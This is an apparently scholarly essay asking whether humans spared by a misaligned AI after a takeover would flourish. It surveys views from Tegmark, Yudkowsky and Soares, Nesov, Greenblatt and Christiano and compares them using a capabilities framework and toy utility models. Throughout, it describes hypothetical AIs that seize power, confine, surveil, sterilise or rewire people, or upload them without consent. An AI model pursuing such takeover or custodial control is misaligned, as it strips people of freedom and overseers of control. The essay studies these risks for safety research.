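# Whether humans spared by a misaligned AI would flourish or only subsist

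## What staying alive requires and what living well requires

Staying alive takes fairly little, while living well takes more, much of it different in kind. An AI that took control without sharing human values might therefore have a reason to keep people alive but no reason to let them live well.

Thirty years after such a takeover, two towns of ten thousand people each could be impossible to tell apart from their medical charts and still offer very different lives. In both, everyone has enough food, clean water, a warm place to sleep and a competent doctor. In the first town, people pick their friends, walk to the coast when they feel like it, build boats, raise children and shut the door when they want to be alone. In the second, each person has a clean room with a camera in it and gets meals on time, but nobody leaves, nothing anyone does makes any difference, and no children have been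 born since the takeover.

Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003) describes a life like the one in the second town. Tegmark (2017) retells it in *Life 3.0*, a physicist's survey of possible futures with AI. In the story, machines take most Americans' jobs, and the unemployed end up in cramped, robot-run housing. They are healthy and safe, but contraceptives in the water prevent them from having children. An economic system and the rich people it serves, rather than a hostile AI, are responsible for these conditions.

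A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals differ from what its makers and humanity want. A *custodian* is a misaligned AI, or a group of them, that holds effectively all power and keeps humans alive. The term doesn't imply affection for them. *Subsistence* means having enough food, water, air, shelter, safety and basic medicine to stay alive. *Flourishing* means having a life that, beyond staying alive, goes well for the person living it. An arrangement could suit the custodian perfectly and still be a bad life for the people inside it.

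### The five goods

Both towns provide subsistence, but the second lacks five goods: community, freedom of movement, meaningful activity, reproduction and privacy. A person can lose any of these and still live for decades.

Community means living among people one has some say in choosing, with the friendships, families and customs that grow out of it. Solitary confinement is the clearest case of its absence. A custodian could also deprive people of community by housing them together but regrouping them every few months, so that no attachment lasts.

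Freedom of movement is the ability to leave a place, whether a room, a town or a continent. People without it live in an enclosure. A very large enclosure might bother few people on an ordinary day, but it would still stop anyone who wanted to see what was outside.

Meaningful activity is activity that matters to the person doing it and makes some difference, such as work, study, art, growing food or serious play. A person confined to an empty room would have none. A pleasant world might also remove it, though less obviously, if the AI has already made every discovery and can supply anything on request.

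Reproduction here means being able to choose whether to have and raise children. A custodian could deny people that choice by sterilising them or by forcing them to have children, and a population count would not reveal the harm in the second case. Reproduction is also the only good whose total loss would end the species without physically harming anyone alive. Humans would die out within about a century unless the custodian extended lifespans or made new people some other way.

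Privacy is having places, conversations and thoughts that the custodian does not observe. People might not know they had lost it, because they could be under complete surveillance all their lives and believe they were alone.

### Checking the list against Nussbaum's

A list of five could easily reflect one writer's taste. One check is to compare it with a list drawn up for a different purpose. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum set out ten "central capabilities" that a decent political order must secure for every citizen. A capability, in the sense she shares with the economist Amartya Sen, is something a person is actually able to do or be. She includes a capability if a life without it would be unworthy of human dignity.

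| | Where it falls among Nussbaum's ten |
|---|---|
| Subsistence | Life; bodily health (nourishment, shelter); security against assault, under bodily integrity |
| Community | Affiliation; emotions, which covers attachment to other people |
| Freedom of movement | Bodily integrity, whose first clause is moving freely from place to place |
| Meaningful activity | Senses, imagination and thought; practical reason, meaning the planning of one's own life; play; work, under control over one's environment |
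| Reproduction | Reproductive health, under bodily health; choice about reproduction, under bodily integrity |
| Privacy | Freedom from unwarranted search and seizure, under control over one's environment |

Four of the five goods match her list well, but privacy gets only half a line in it. Her list also includes several things that the five goods leave out: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world, taking part in the political choices that govern one's life, holding property, and being treated as a person of equal worth.

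Omitting nature leaves a gap, because a custodian could wreck the biosphere and keep people in a sealed shelter with all five goods, and they would still lack something important. Leaving out politics is easier to defend. A custodian holds effectively all power by definition, so the people under it never have a secure say in the decisions that matter most to them. They might run their own town council, but only for as long as the custodian allowed it. Since this is true under every custodian, including politics would not help distinguish good custody from bad.

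Nussbaum requires an ample threshold of all ten capabilities and denies that a surplus of one can make up for a lack of another. In her example, people whose constitution protects religious freedom have a claim against a government that violates it, even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. By that standard, nobody under a custodian has what justice requires, whatever the AI's motives. But her theory covers what governments owe their citizens, and she says it is not meant to be a full account of a good life. Flourishing, in the looser sense used for spared humans, comes in degrees, and many people have had lives that were good for them under kings they could not remove.

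Two other parts of her account also apply here. The first is that capabilities are opportunities, which a person may use or leave alone. In Sen's example, a starving person and a fasting person are equally short of food, but only the fasting person could eat. Similarly, a hermit chooses to live alone and a prisoner does not, and a couple may be childless by choice or because their water supply made them infertile. A custodian therefore provides the five goods only if people can choose whether to use them. The second is that deprivation can stop people from using abilities they have already developed, which she compares to imprisonment, or can keep the abilities from developing at all. The first generation under a custodian would mostly be unable to use abilities they already had. Their children, if the custodian allowed any, could fail to develop those abilities and might never learn what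 they had missed.

People's reports of happiness are an unreliable measure of how well they live, Sen argued, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. He pointed to women whose preferences had settled around their second-class status, and Nussbaum takes up his argument in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. After thirty years, the residents of the second town might report that they were content, but this would be weak evidence that their lives were going well. Someone who thinks that a good life just is a life that feels good will not accept this. A takeover would not settle that old disagreement, but it would make it more pressing, because a custodian might resort to *manufactured contentment*, which is satisfaction produced by acting on people's minds instead of improving their circumstances.

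### Why an AI might spare anyone

These requirements matter only if humans might survive, and some people think that is very unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, and they regard survival scenarios as a distraction from that.

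In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, human extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of living people die in expectation. The second figure combines the 25% chance that everyone dies with roughly 35% of people dying in the other three quarters of cases. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the numbers show only that a serious researcher in the field considers survival a real possibility.

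His definition of death is also wider than the usual one. It includes rewiring people without their consent so that they become, in effect, someone else. He would therefore count a population remade to adore its AI as dead. The definition also includes *uploading* a person, which means scanning the brain and running it as software, if the person would object on reflection.

In these estimates, human survival depends on the AIs' motives. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and perhaps 30% likely that they would have a large one. This motivation is only to keep humans alive, and he notes that a very small one would not necessarily stop an AI from boiling the oceans while it kept people in a shelter.

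The literature offers five main reasons an AI might spare humans. One is *weak kindness*, a small direct concern for humans. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that an AI might acquire some of this concern from training on human writing or from alignment work that partly succeeds. He compares it to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would not want the octopuses to die out or suffer if preventing it took trivial resources and was completely safe.

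An AI might also want data that humans generate. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that seeks "truths" of the sort people tend to express, but they do not think it would keep people around to get those truths. Or an AI might preserve humans as a relic or a species, which Tegmark compares to keeping pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums.

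Another reason to spare people is that other powerful beings might reward the AI for it. Greenblatt has in mind aliens whom the AI eventually meets, and also "acausal" trade, in which two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. The last reason is that the AI may still need or benefit from human labour, for example if it cannot yet run mines and power stations by itself. This reason would presumably fade as the machines improved.

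Of these motives, only weak kindness involves the AI caring about the people themselves. Wanting data, relics or labour is a *narrow motive*, a reason to keep humans that is not concern for how their lives go. Payment is an odd case, because the AI need not care about humans at all and how their lives go depends entirely on what the payer asked for. It takes far fewer resources to satisfy a payer who wants humans to exist than one who wants them to be happy.

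Motive matters because providing the five goods uses the custodian's resources and can put it at risk. The *resource share* is the fraction of all the matter, energy or time available to the custodian that it uses for humans. The *security cost* of a human freedom is the added risk that the custodian will be harmed or challenged, plus the burden of guarding against that risk. For example, people who can travel, meet others and talk unobserved can plot against the custodian, however feebly.

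### Three levels of provision

Tegmark describes a dozen long-run outcomes of advanced AI, and three of them make a useful scale. He ranks them by the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, which runs from food and safety at the bottom to purpose near the top.

Tegmark's *zookeeper* AI meets humans' basic physiological and safety needs and enriches their habitat enough to make them interesting to watch. The humans feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament it. Tegmark adds that zoos are designed to please the visitors rather than the pandas.

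The *benevolent dictator* meets human needs up to and including education and fun. It abolishes poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, wilderness or parties, and people may move between them. They also have a bracelet or implant that can watch, punish, sedate or kill them, and the AI limits how many children they have. Of the five goods, they have ample community and movement, limited reproduction and no privacy. It is doubtful that they have meaningful activity, since many come to find life pleasant but pointless because the AI has already done the science and any challenge left is entertainment.

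In the best of the three worlds, the *protector god* aims to give people meaning and purpose. It intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in charge of their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many doubt it exists. It also closely monitors everything they do without their knowledge, so this world lacks privacy too.

Tegmark classes the protector god and the benevolent dictator as "friendly" AIs, built to increase human happiness. Of the three scenarios, only the zookeeper is plainly a custodian in the sense defined above. The other two show what generous provision would look like, and people disagree about whether a misaligned AI would ever provide that much.

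There are three main views. Nesov holds that an AI willing to spare humans at all would let them live about as well as their small share of resources allows, since this would take hardly any more than keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that keeping people free and happy is almost never the most efficient way for an AI to get what it wants from humans, so people would flourish only if the AI really cared about them. The third view, from economics, is that human welfare would depend on bargaining power, meaning what people could still produce and whether they could withhold it.

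## The view that an AI willing to spare humans would let them flourish

Nesov thinks the hard part is getting an AI to spare humans at all. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives his four-step argument that humans who are spared would live well.

1. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, runs short of matter and energy but not of skill. In the long run its only limits are the matter within reach, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe.
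2. Once its technology is mature, the AI has no use for humans. It therefore runs no process that extracts something from them and hurts them along the way, as factory farms do to animals and conquerors did to the people they subdued.
3. When the AI is much stronger than humans, looking after them is cheap. The machinery that keeps their world pleasant, and stops them causing trouble, takes up only a fraction of the resources the AI has already set aside for them.
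4. If humans survive, then, their lives go about as well as their share of resources allows.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about skill. Suppose a town has one hectare for a park. A good park costs the town more than a dull one, largely because good designers and gardeners charge more. An AI that could design parks with almost no effort would need about the same resources for either. Both parks would take up the whole hectare, so the AI would save almost nothing by making the park dull.

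Nesov thinks living well takes more than comfort, and he expects the AI to leave some problems unsolved so that people still have challenges of their own. That would fix the lack of challenge in life under Tegmark's benevolent dictator. An AI clever enough to see that people need something to do could leave them problems to solve without using extra resources.

In the discussion under the essay, he gave rough odds of 20% for extinction, 2% for a future in which humanity gets a large part of the universe, and 1% for "s-risks". That term usually refers to suffering on an astronomical scale, but he extended it to cover any warping of humanity's future that people would reject on reflection, given the resources they had. The town with a camera in every room and no children would presumably count. That leaves about 77% for disempowerment with a decent life. So he expects no such warping in roughly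 79 of every 80 futures where humanity survives, which is a lot of confidence about an event with no precedent.

### What humans would still lose

Nesov doesn't consider this a good outcome. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and humans would permanently be limited to a tiny fraction of them. A given amount of matter can support only so much computing, so nobody could grow to the level of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as usable energy runs out everywhere, humanity's small share would also limit how long people and civilisations could last.

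Nesov's *Levels of Doom* (2025) contrasts disempowerment with "eutopia", where any biological human who wanted to could become something greater, with no fixed limit on how important they could become. In a future that fell short of eutopia, AIs might not let people grow at all, or might let a few become powerful only in ornamental roles. Nesov considers this lost potential the one serious harm that disempowerment has to involve, because it is the only one that would take a lot of physical matter to put right. The loss may still seem remote to someone who wants a family, a boat and a long healthy life.

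A more immediate problem is who would flourish. By "the future of humanity" Nesov means everything that grows out of present civilisation, which might include few biological humans or none. He thinks the AI might use the fewest resources by digitising everyone early, then running them as uploads or rebuilding their bodies when that was more convenient. The AI would have reason to act quickly, because he estimates that every few years of delay puts another galaxy permanently out of reach. He also allows that an AI willing to spare very few resources could skip the uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives, with AIs playing the role of the first generation of humans, though he acknowledges that this would kill everyone now alive.

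So the argument more strongly supports the claim that some humans would flourish than the claim that people living today would. By Greenblatt's definition of death, some of the uploads would count as dead too.

To keep humans within their allotted resources, the AI has to make sure they can do no damage. Nesov suggests it might do this by having them live in a simulation, with no direct access to the physical world. He adds that this wouldn't require tampering with their minds. They could presumably travel far inside the simulation, but they could not leave it.

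*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), another of his essays, asks whether people's decisions would still be their own if a superintelligence could predict them all and carried them all out. He thinks they could be, because the laws of physics already carry out everything people do and he doesn't think this takes their decisions away. An AI would take a decision away if it changed the person, for example by rewriting their brain. To distinguish carrying out someone's decisions from changing the person, he proposes imagining all the ways their life might go, discarding those where a superintelligence or an expert swindler reshapes the person, and seeing what they decide in the rest.

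A reader objected that the more likely danger was a more ordinary one, in which people would defer to the AI and lose skills they no longer practised. Nesov replied that he was only disputing the idea that humans naturally become unnecessary in such a world. This doesn't really answer the objection, because people could keep every decision, in his sense, and still become bad at making them.

### Where slight caring might come from

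This view depends on the AI caring about humans at least slightly. Nesov calls minimal alignment "a necessary premise" and concedes that the small amount of resources needed to keep humans "only helps up to a point".

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it. Minds form their preferences messily, he wrote, and he suspected that most don't end up with a simple, coherent set of goals. Humans, for example, care a little about all sorts of things. They would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano could see the chance that an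 AI cares a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Christiano compared the caring he had in mind to the way people care about cows. They like how cows look, but they also care a little about the actual cows getting what the cows want. If an AI cared about people in this way, its kindness would bear directly on whether they flourished, because what people want includes friends, children and privacy. He also argued that a mind with many loosely connected wants has more chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind.

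The evidence is thin. Humans are the only species anyone has been able to check, and their record of acting on tiny priorities is mixed. A reader of Nesov's essay repeated Yudkowsky's argument that leaving Earth its sunlight would be about as small a sacrifice for the AI as a few dollars is for a billionaire, yet billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them. Nesov replied that billionaires face more such requests than they could afford, whereas humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous case. The reader still objected that a superintelligence might see humanity as just one more individual asking for money.

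Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that people and organisations almost never do a good job on priorities that are extremely small, need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because even a trivial task takes some attention. An AI might therefore prefer that humans live but never get around to arranging it. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely in an AI that is already running a vast industrial expansion. He also worries that an impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and that several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. Taking these problems together, he puts the chance that a small motive fails to save people at around 20%.

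### Slight caring and a slight share

Another reply to Greenblatt questions whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would devote even a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents fills the whole fruit bowl with peaches instead of making 1% of it apples. An AI that cares a little about humans and a lot about something else might likewise devote everything to the latter, unless its other desires have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before.

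Suppose an AI controls 10,001 galaxies and gives its own projects 100 times as much weight as humans. It keeps *x* galaxies for itself and gives humans *h*. In the linear version, every galaxy is worth as much as the last, so the AI's total satisfaction is 100*x* + *h*. In the concave version, each additional galaxy is worth less than the last, and its total satisfaction is 100√*x* + √*h*.

| | Humans get nothing | Humans get 1 galaxy | Humans get 100 galaxies |
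|---|---|---|---|
| Linear AI | 1,000,100 | 1,000,001 | 990,200 |
| Concave AI | 10,000.5 | 10,001 | 9,960.4 |

Both AIs care about humans, with the same weights, but the linear AI does best by giving them nothing, while the concave AI does best by giving them exactly one galaxy. At that point, the last bit of matter the concave AI gives them is worth as much to it as if it had kept it.

The linear AI also never settles on a small share. If its concern for humans rose from 1 to 99, they would still get nothing, and at 101 they would get everything. Another reader of Nesov's essay complained that permanent disempowerment rests on a very fragile balance, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share real power. That criticism is fair if the AI is linear. The balance isn't fragile if the AI is concave, because doubling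 its concern for humans only raises their share from one galaxy to about four.

An AI can also value galaxies in proportion to how many it gets and still dislike killing people. In an example made up by a reader of Greenblatt's notes, an AI loses 1 point for each human death, gains 10 for each star that humans use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. But it would never give humans a star just to improve their lives, because it would lose 990 points each time. The reader thought these humans would be alive and "plausibly happy" but have little beyond what that required. The reader also thought training had only about a 1% chance of producing such an AI.

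Even human survival is doubtful in that example if the AI can reach billions of galaxies. Four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each contain 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so the eight million stars this AI would give up are about one part in fifty trillion. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. For this AI to keep them alive, the true share would have to be about 50,000 times smaller than a billionth. A fixed dislike of killing that is large compared with the value of one solar system is tiny compared with that of everything the AI could reach.

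Greenblatt replied that he had never assumed diminishing returns. By slight caring he means being willing to spend perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on something, however rich one is. A preference that could be outweighed by gaining one more galaxy wouldn't qualify. He finds this kind of caring natural because humans have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. The objector agreed that this describes humans but thought it a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results.

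The objector's second argument was about plans with many steps. Suppose an AI's choices are somewhat random, and it chooses to preserve Earth one time in ten. If preserving Earth takes six steps and the AI chooses afresh at each one, its chance of completing the plan is one in a million. This argument works only if the AI can't commit to a plan, which seems a strange limitation for an AI able to take over the world. The argument about diminishing returns is much harder to dismiss.

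*Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay whose title refers to the imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, observes that writing about AI risk, especially Yudkowsky's, tends to picture misaligned AIs as rather utilitarian and bent on covering the universe with one favourite thing. The linear AI is the simplest version of that picture. Neither the picture's popularity nor the fact that humans are different is evidence about which kind of AI to expect. If the AI is linear, Nesov's conclusion fails because humans get no share for it to manage well.

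### Rules about people who already exist

An AI might not use this arithmetic to decide how to treat humans. A decent person doesn't murder a neighbour for their land, because they treat the neighbour as off limits rather than comparing the neighbour's value with the land's. Nesov thinks AIs that learned from human culture might well pick up a similar respect for the boundaries of beings who already exist. Such an AI needn't like humans or want more of them, and it wouldn't create any if there were none. It would leave existing humans alone because they were there first, and would do the same for Nesov's octopuses.

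Because this is a rule rather than one consideration to be weighed against others, a larger gain doesn't automatically override it. Nesov used to doubt that the rule would last, because a superintelligence pursuing a precise goal has no obvious reason to keep a rule that gets in its way. He changed his mind after thinking about where the precise goal would come from. If earlier AIs with messy, humanlike scruples competently design the superintelligence, they won't give it a goal that violates those scruples. This is plausible, but it assumes that the early AIs have the scruples and can solve an alignment problem that their makers have not yet solved.

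Life for people left alone would be nearly the reverse of life in the town with the clean rooms and regular meals. Without the AI interfering or doing everything for them, they would have privacy, children, each other's company and plenty to do. But they might not have its medicine, or its help when the harvest failed.

### Whether the keeper would learn what people need

To do more than leave people alone, an AI has to know what is good for them, and one participant in the online debate argues that this is easy to learn. A guide to keeping humans alive, written for an alien zookeeper who already understood Earth's biochemistry, might take only a few kilobytes to a few megabytes. A keeper who cared about humans would then want to learn more, and AI companies have already trained their models on most of the many books about what makes people happy. The participant worries more that an AI's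 care for humans might not consistently outweigh the ambition and power-seeking it could have picked up from human writing or from its training.

That seems right about knowledge, since an AI able to defeat humanity could surely work out that people get lonely. But what it chooses to study will depend on what it cares about. It will study loneliness if it cares how people's lives go, but birth rates and nutrition if it cares how many people there are. Learning will make it better at getting what it already wants, and those who reject Nesov's view worry mainly that its wants will be distorted.

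The argument that letting humans flourish would take little extra from the AI has the same gap. Suppose that keeping humans alive means giving up 100 points of whatever else the AI wants, and that letting them live well means giving up 1 more. An AI that values their survival at 150 points and their living well at 2 will do both. If it values their survival at 150 but puts no value on how they live, it will keep them alive and won't give up the extra point. Nesov might answer that a skilled enough AI could let them live well without giving up anything more, as with the park, but this second AI would then be indifferent between giving them a good life and a bad one.

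## The view that narrow motives would not produce flourishing

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI like this would stay indifferent. A good life nearly always uses up something, even if only a little space or a little of the keeper's attention, and an AI that puts no value on good lives will have another use for it. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say their replies to hopeful readers repeatedly make two points, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The point about efficiency applies to an AI that keeps people for a narrow motive. Their case is harder to make for a weakly kind AI, where the question is whether it would care in the right way.

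### An AI that values symmetry

Their main example, from the same supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an AI that values symmetry. They chose symmetry because it sounds neutral, whereas pleasant words like "truth" and "beauty" can distract hopeful people from asking what an AI that loved those things would do. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, believed that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because humans are good at simplifying. One could just as easily argue that an AI that valued symmetry would love humans, because human bodies have matching left and right sides and human factories make huge numbers of car wheels.

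But an AI that valued symmetry could get more of it by rearranging the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and by turning civilisation into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same mistake in the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, although there are more efficient ways to generate both.

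They then suppose that the AI has a peculiar idea of symmetry by which humans rank very highly. This still doesn't protect the people now alive, because they are not the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI would get more of what it wants by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical person it could find, or by engineering more symmetrical humans. Reproduction would continue in a sense, but nobody would choose to have a child. Even farmers with a fairly personal relationship to their cattle don't let them mate as they like, because the farm's future profits depend on the breeding.

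The AI would also have no reason to let its perfect specimens move around freely. People who travel and build things take up more room than people in stacked cells, and some of them get injured. Compact storage that uses few resources would let the AI keep more people, as egg producers found with hens. By this point people have lost all five goods, even though the AI isn't hostile to any of them.

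The argument about rearranging atoms is a reason to expect extinction, so it doesn't apply if humans are spared. The rest still applies, and it depends on the general principle that promoting human welfare is rarely the best way to achieve a goal that isn't about human welfare. The arrangement that yields the most symmetry, or the most of anything else, would be the one in which people live best only by coincidence.

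The principle applies even if good living conditions take only slightly more resources than bare survival. Suppose an AI wants as many living humans as possible and has 10,000 units of resources to use on them. Keeping a person alive takes 1 unit in a cell and 1.01 units in a pleasant town. The AI can keep 10,000 people in cells or about 9,900 in towns, so it chooses cells. If it wanted only 5,000 people, cells would still save it 50 units for other uses.

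The principle has exceptions, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares write "almost". If giving people a good life takes no extra resources, the AI has no reason to withhold it. A narrow goal can also require some of the conditions of a good life, as it might if the AI wanted data on how people behave when left alone. The reasoning also assumes an AI that pursues the last 1%. An AI content with roughly enough symmetry might never build the cells.

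### Life in an exhibit

Tegmark's zookeeper AI also has a narrow motive, but its humans live better than the symmetrical ones. It keeps at least a minimal breeding population as an entertaining curiosity and designs their enclosure for its own purposes, so it preserves only the goods that make a better exhibit. People who talk, quarrel and build things are presumably more interesting to watch than people lying on bunks, so the AI might well provide company and something to do. It has no such reason to let anyone leave or to give them privacy, and it would probably decide who has children by how many specimens it needs. It would stop providing for them if it lost interest in humans.

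An AI interested in human history might not need living people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve human brains "in amber" or keep a digital file of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged.

Tegmark describes another way humans could end up in a zoo. People build a friendly AI and design it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. The AI confines them to a "happiness factory", where it keeps them fed, healthy and entertained with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other things. In this scenario, humans are confined even though the AI's goal is about people and their happiness.

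### Human values with a piece missing

Yudkowsky and Soares think weak kindness would often go wrong in a similar way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, distinguishes an AI that has all of humanity's values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of those values. Hopes for a small but pleasant human future usually assume the first kind.

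Suppose the concave AI, which values each extra galaxy less than the one before, controls 10,006 galaxies. If it gives its own projects a weight of 100 and gives subsistence and each of the five goods a weight of 1, it does best by keeping 10,000 galaxies and spending one on subsistence and one on each good. If it instead values subsistence and four of the goods as highly as its own projects but gives community no weight, humans get more than 8,000 galaxies and everyone lives alone. An AI wouldn't literally provide privacy by allocating galaxies, but the same thing happens with any resource that the goods have to share.

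In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values *L* attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so more of any attribute leaves less for the rest. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level in that state. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

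How bad this is depends on how low the minimum goes, which for community is solitary confinement. A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the person ends up worse off without limit, but it requires at least one neglected attribute that can fall far enough, and an AI that insists on keeping people alive puts some limit on how far their conditions can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better if the objective refers to every attribute or if the person can revise it along the way, though a custodian's subjects couldn't count on being allowed to revise it.

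In one of their illustrations, a system recommends online content and optimises only for advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Things improve overall for users at first, then get worse as the system sacrifices more and more of the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Good behaviour early on is therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing from the system's objective. Yudkowsky and Soares object in the same way to inferring that an AI is 95% nice because it acts nicely 95% of the time.

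Their own example is a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever, so little meaningful activity would remain. They don't think this outcome is plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

### How one preference distorts another

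Even an AI with a real wish to preserve humanity would have other wishes that affect what it preserves. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to human conservation. People fight for pandas but gave little attention to the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog. Screwworm fly larvae eat their way through living animals. With good enough technology, many nature lovers would surely equip the flies with an anaesthetic or have them lay their eggs in plants, because they want to preserve nature but also hate agony.

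An AI might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find the screwworm. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it making a new breed of humans with music or loneliness removed. Removing loneliness is one way an AI could make people content, because losing their community would no longer hurt them.

Soares had made a related point in his exchange with Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But it might preserve only an optimised facsimile of humanity, much as conservationists might end up with a version of nature tuned to their own tastes. He counted that as the AI having killed everyone. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI keeps a facsimile of this kind in the form of bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves.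 They sit in something like offices, watch readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives.

Christiano's comparison with cows is one reply. In a comment on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he wrote that if people cared only about how cows look, they could replace them with highly optimised cow-shaped objects. He thinks people care about actual cows, and an AI that cared about actual humans in the same way would not want to replace them with copies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that such caring would survive much reflection. He expected that an AI that still had some concern for humanlike things would judge them against an exaggerated ideal of a human, which living people would not match.

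Neither can cite a mind that has thought as long and as hard as a superintelligence could. Still, Soares's point shows that "preserving humanity" is too vague to be reassuring, since a custodian could satisfy it with a population that resembles present humans only in general shape.

### Free people getting what they want

Even a preference aimed directly at flourishing could fail to produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up the idea of "free people getting what they want" from its training text, as one preference among millions, and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. They list seven ways the AI could understand the phrase, as illustrations and not predictions, and most of them give people something they would hate. Together, four of the seven damage all five goods.

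The AI might grant people's wishes within a fixed energy budget, and separate everyone so that nobody can use a wish to kill anyone else. This would destroy community, leaving people with powerful wishes and no friends to talk them out of bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that all but the most careful people would ruin their minds or their lives.

The AI might also govern permanently by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest. People could still make friends and sail boats, but for tens of thousands of years even the wisest reformer could not change how society lived, so a large part of meaningful activity would be lost. It is hard to think of an earlier decade whose values most people would now want to live under forever, and the same may be true of the 2020s.

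The AI might also decide that all animals count about as much as people. It would then arrange the world to suit nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. It would have an obvious reason to restrict human reproduction, since the space and food that one more child needs would support a vast number of worms.

The last of the four is close to what Nesov expects. The AI scans everyone's brain, runs the scans in a simulated environment and leaves people to themselves. Then the first person to master the workings of the environment becomes its permanent dictator, "until the stars die out". Nobody could leave, and the dictator could watch everyone, so people would lose both freedom of movement and privacy. The other goods would depend on what the dictator chose to allow. An AI could prevent this with fairly simple safeguards, but only if it were motivated to, and an AI that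 took "free" to mean "without interference" might not be.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness doesn't work like this. When people try to help a creature and it clearly dislikes the help, they try something else. In his view, respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy too, and most people would consult the beneficiaries first. Consultation would prevent the case of the solitary wishers, who would object right away. It would do little in the nematode case, because that AI already knows that people object and thinks the worms matter more in total.

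Soares was more worried about help that people accept. They might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He wrote that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant answered that a helper who feared this could leave the creatures alone and not give them any power. That seems a decent answer for an AI that cares about getting it right, and people would at least still have each other.

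### What it would take to show that flourishing is unlikely

There are several coherent ways for an AI to keep people alive and miserable, so being spared does not guarantee flourishing. Christiano agrees. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he called it "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, had asked why an AI that inherited a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also inherit a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others, or of watching enemies suffer. Christiano answered that he had only been disputing the claim that AIs would care so little either way that they would use people for their atoms.

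Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than this. They call the right kind of caring "a small, narrow target" and think that AI companies would probably miss it. The efficiency principle nearly establishes that narrow motives would not produce flourishing, provided that the AI optimises hard and a good life takes at least some resources. A list of bad readings doesn't give the same support to the claim about weak kindness. Their list has seven, but even seven thousand would be weak evidence of how often a particular learner would misunderstand the phrase. A child could misunderstand "be home by ten" in many ways but usually doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain how training gives AIs their preferences and why those preferences would fall outside the target.

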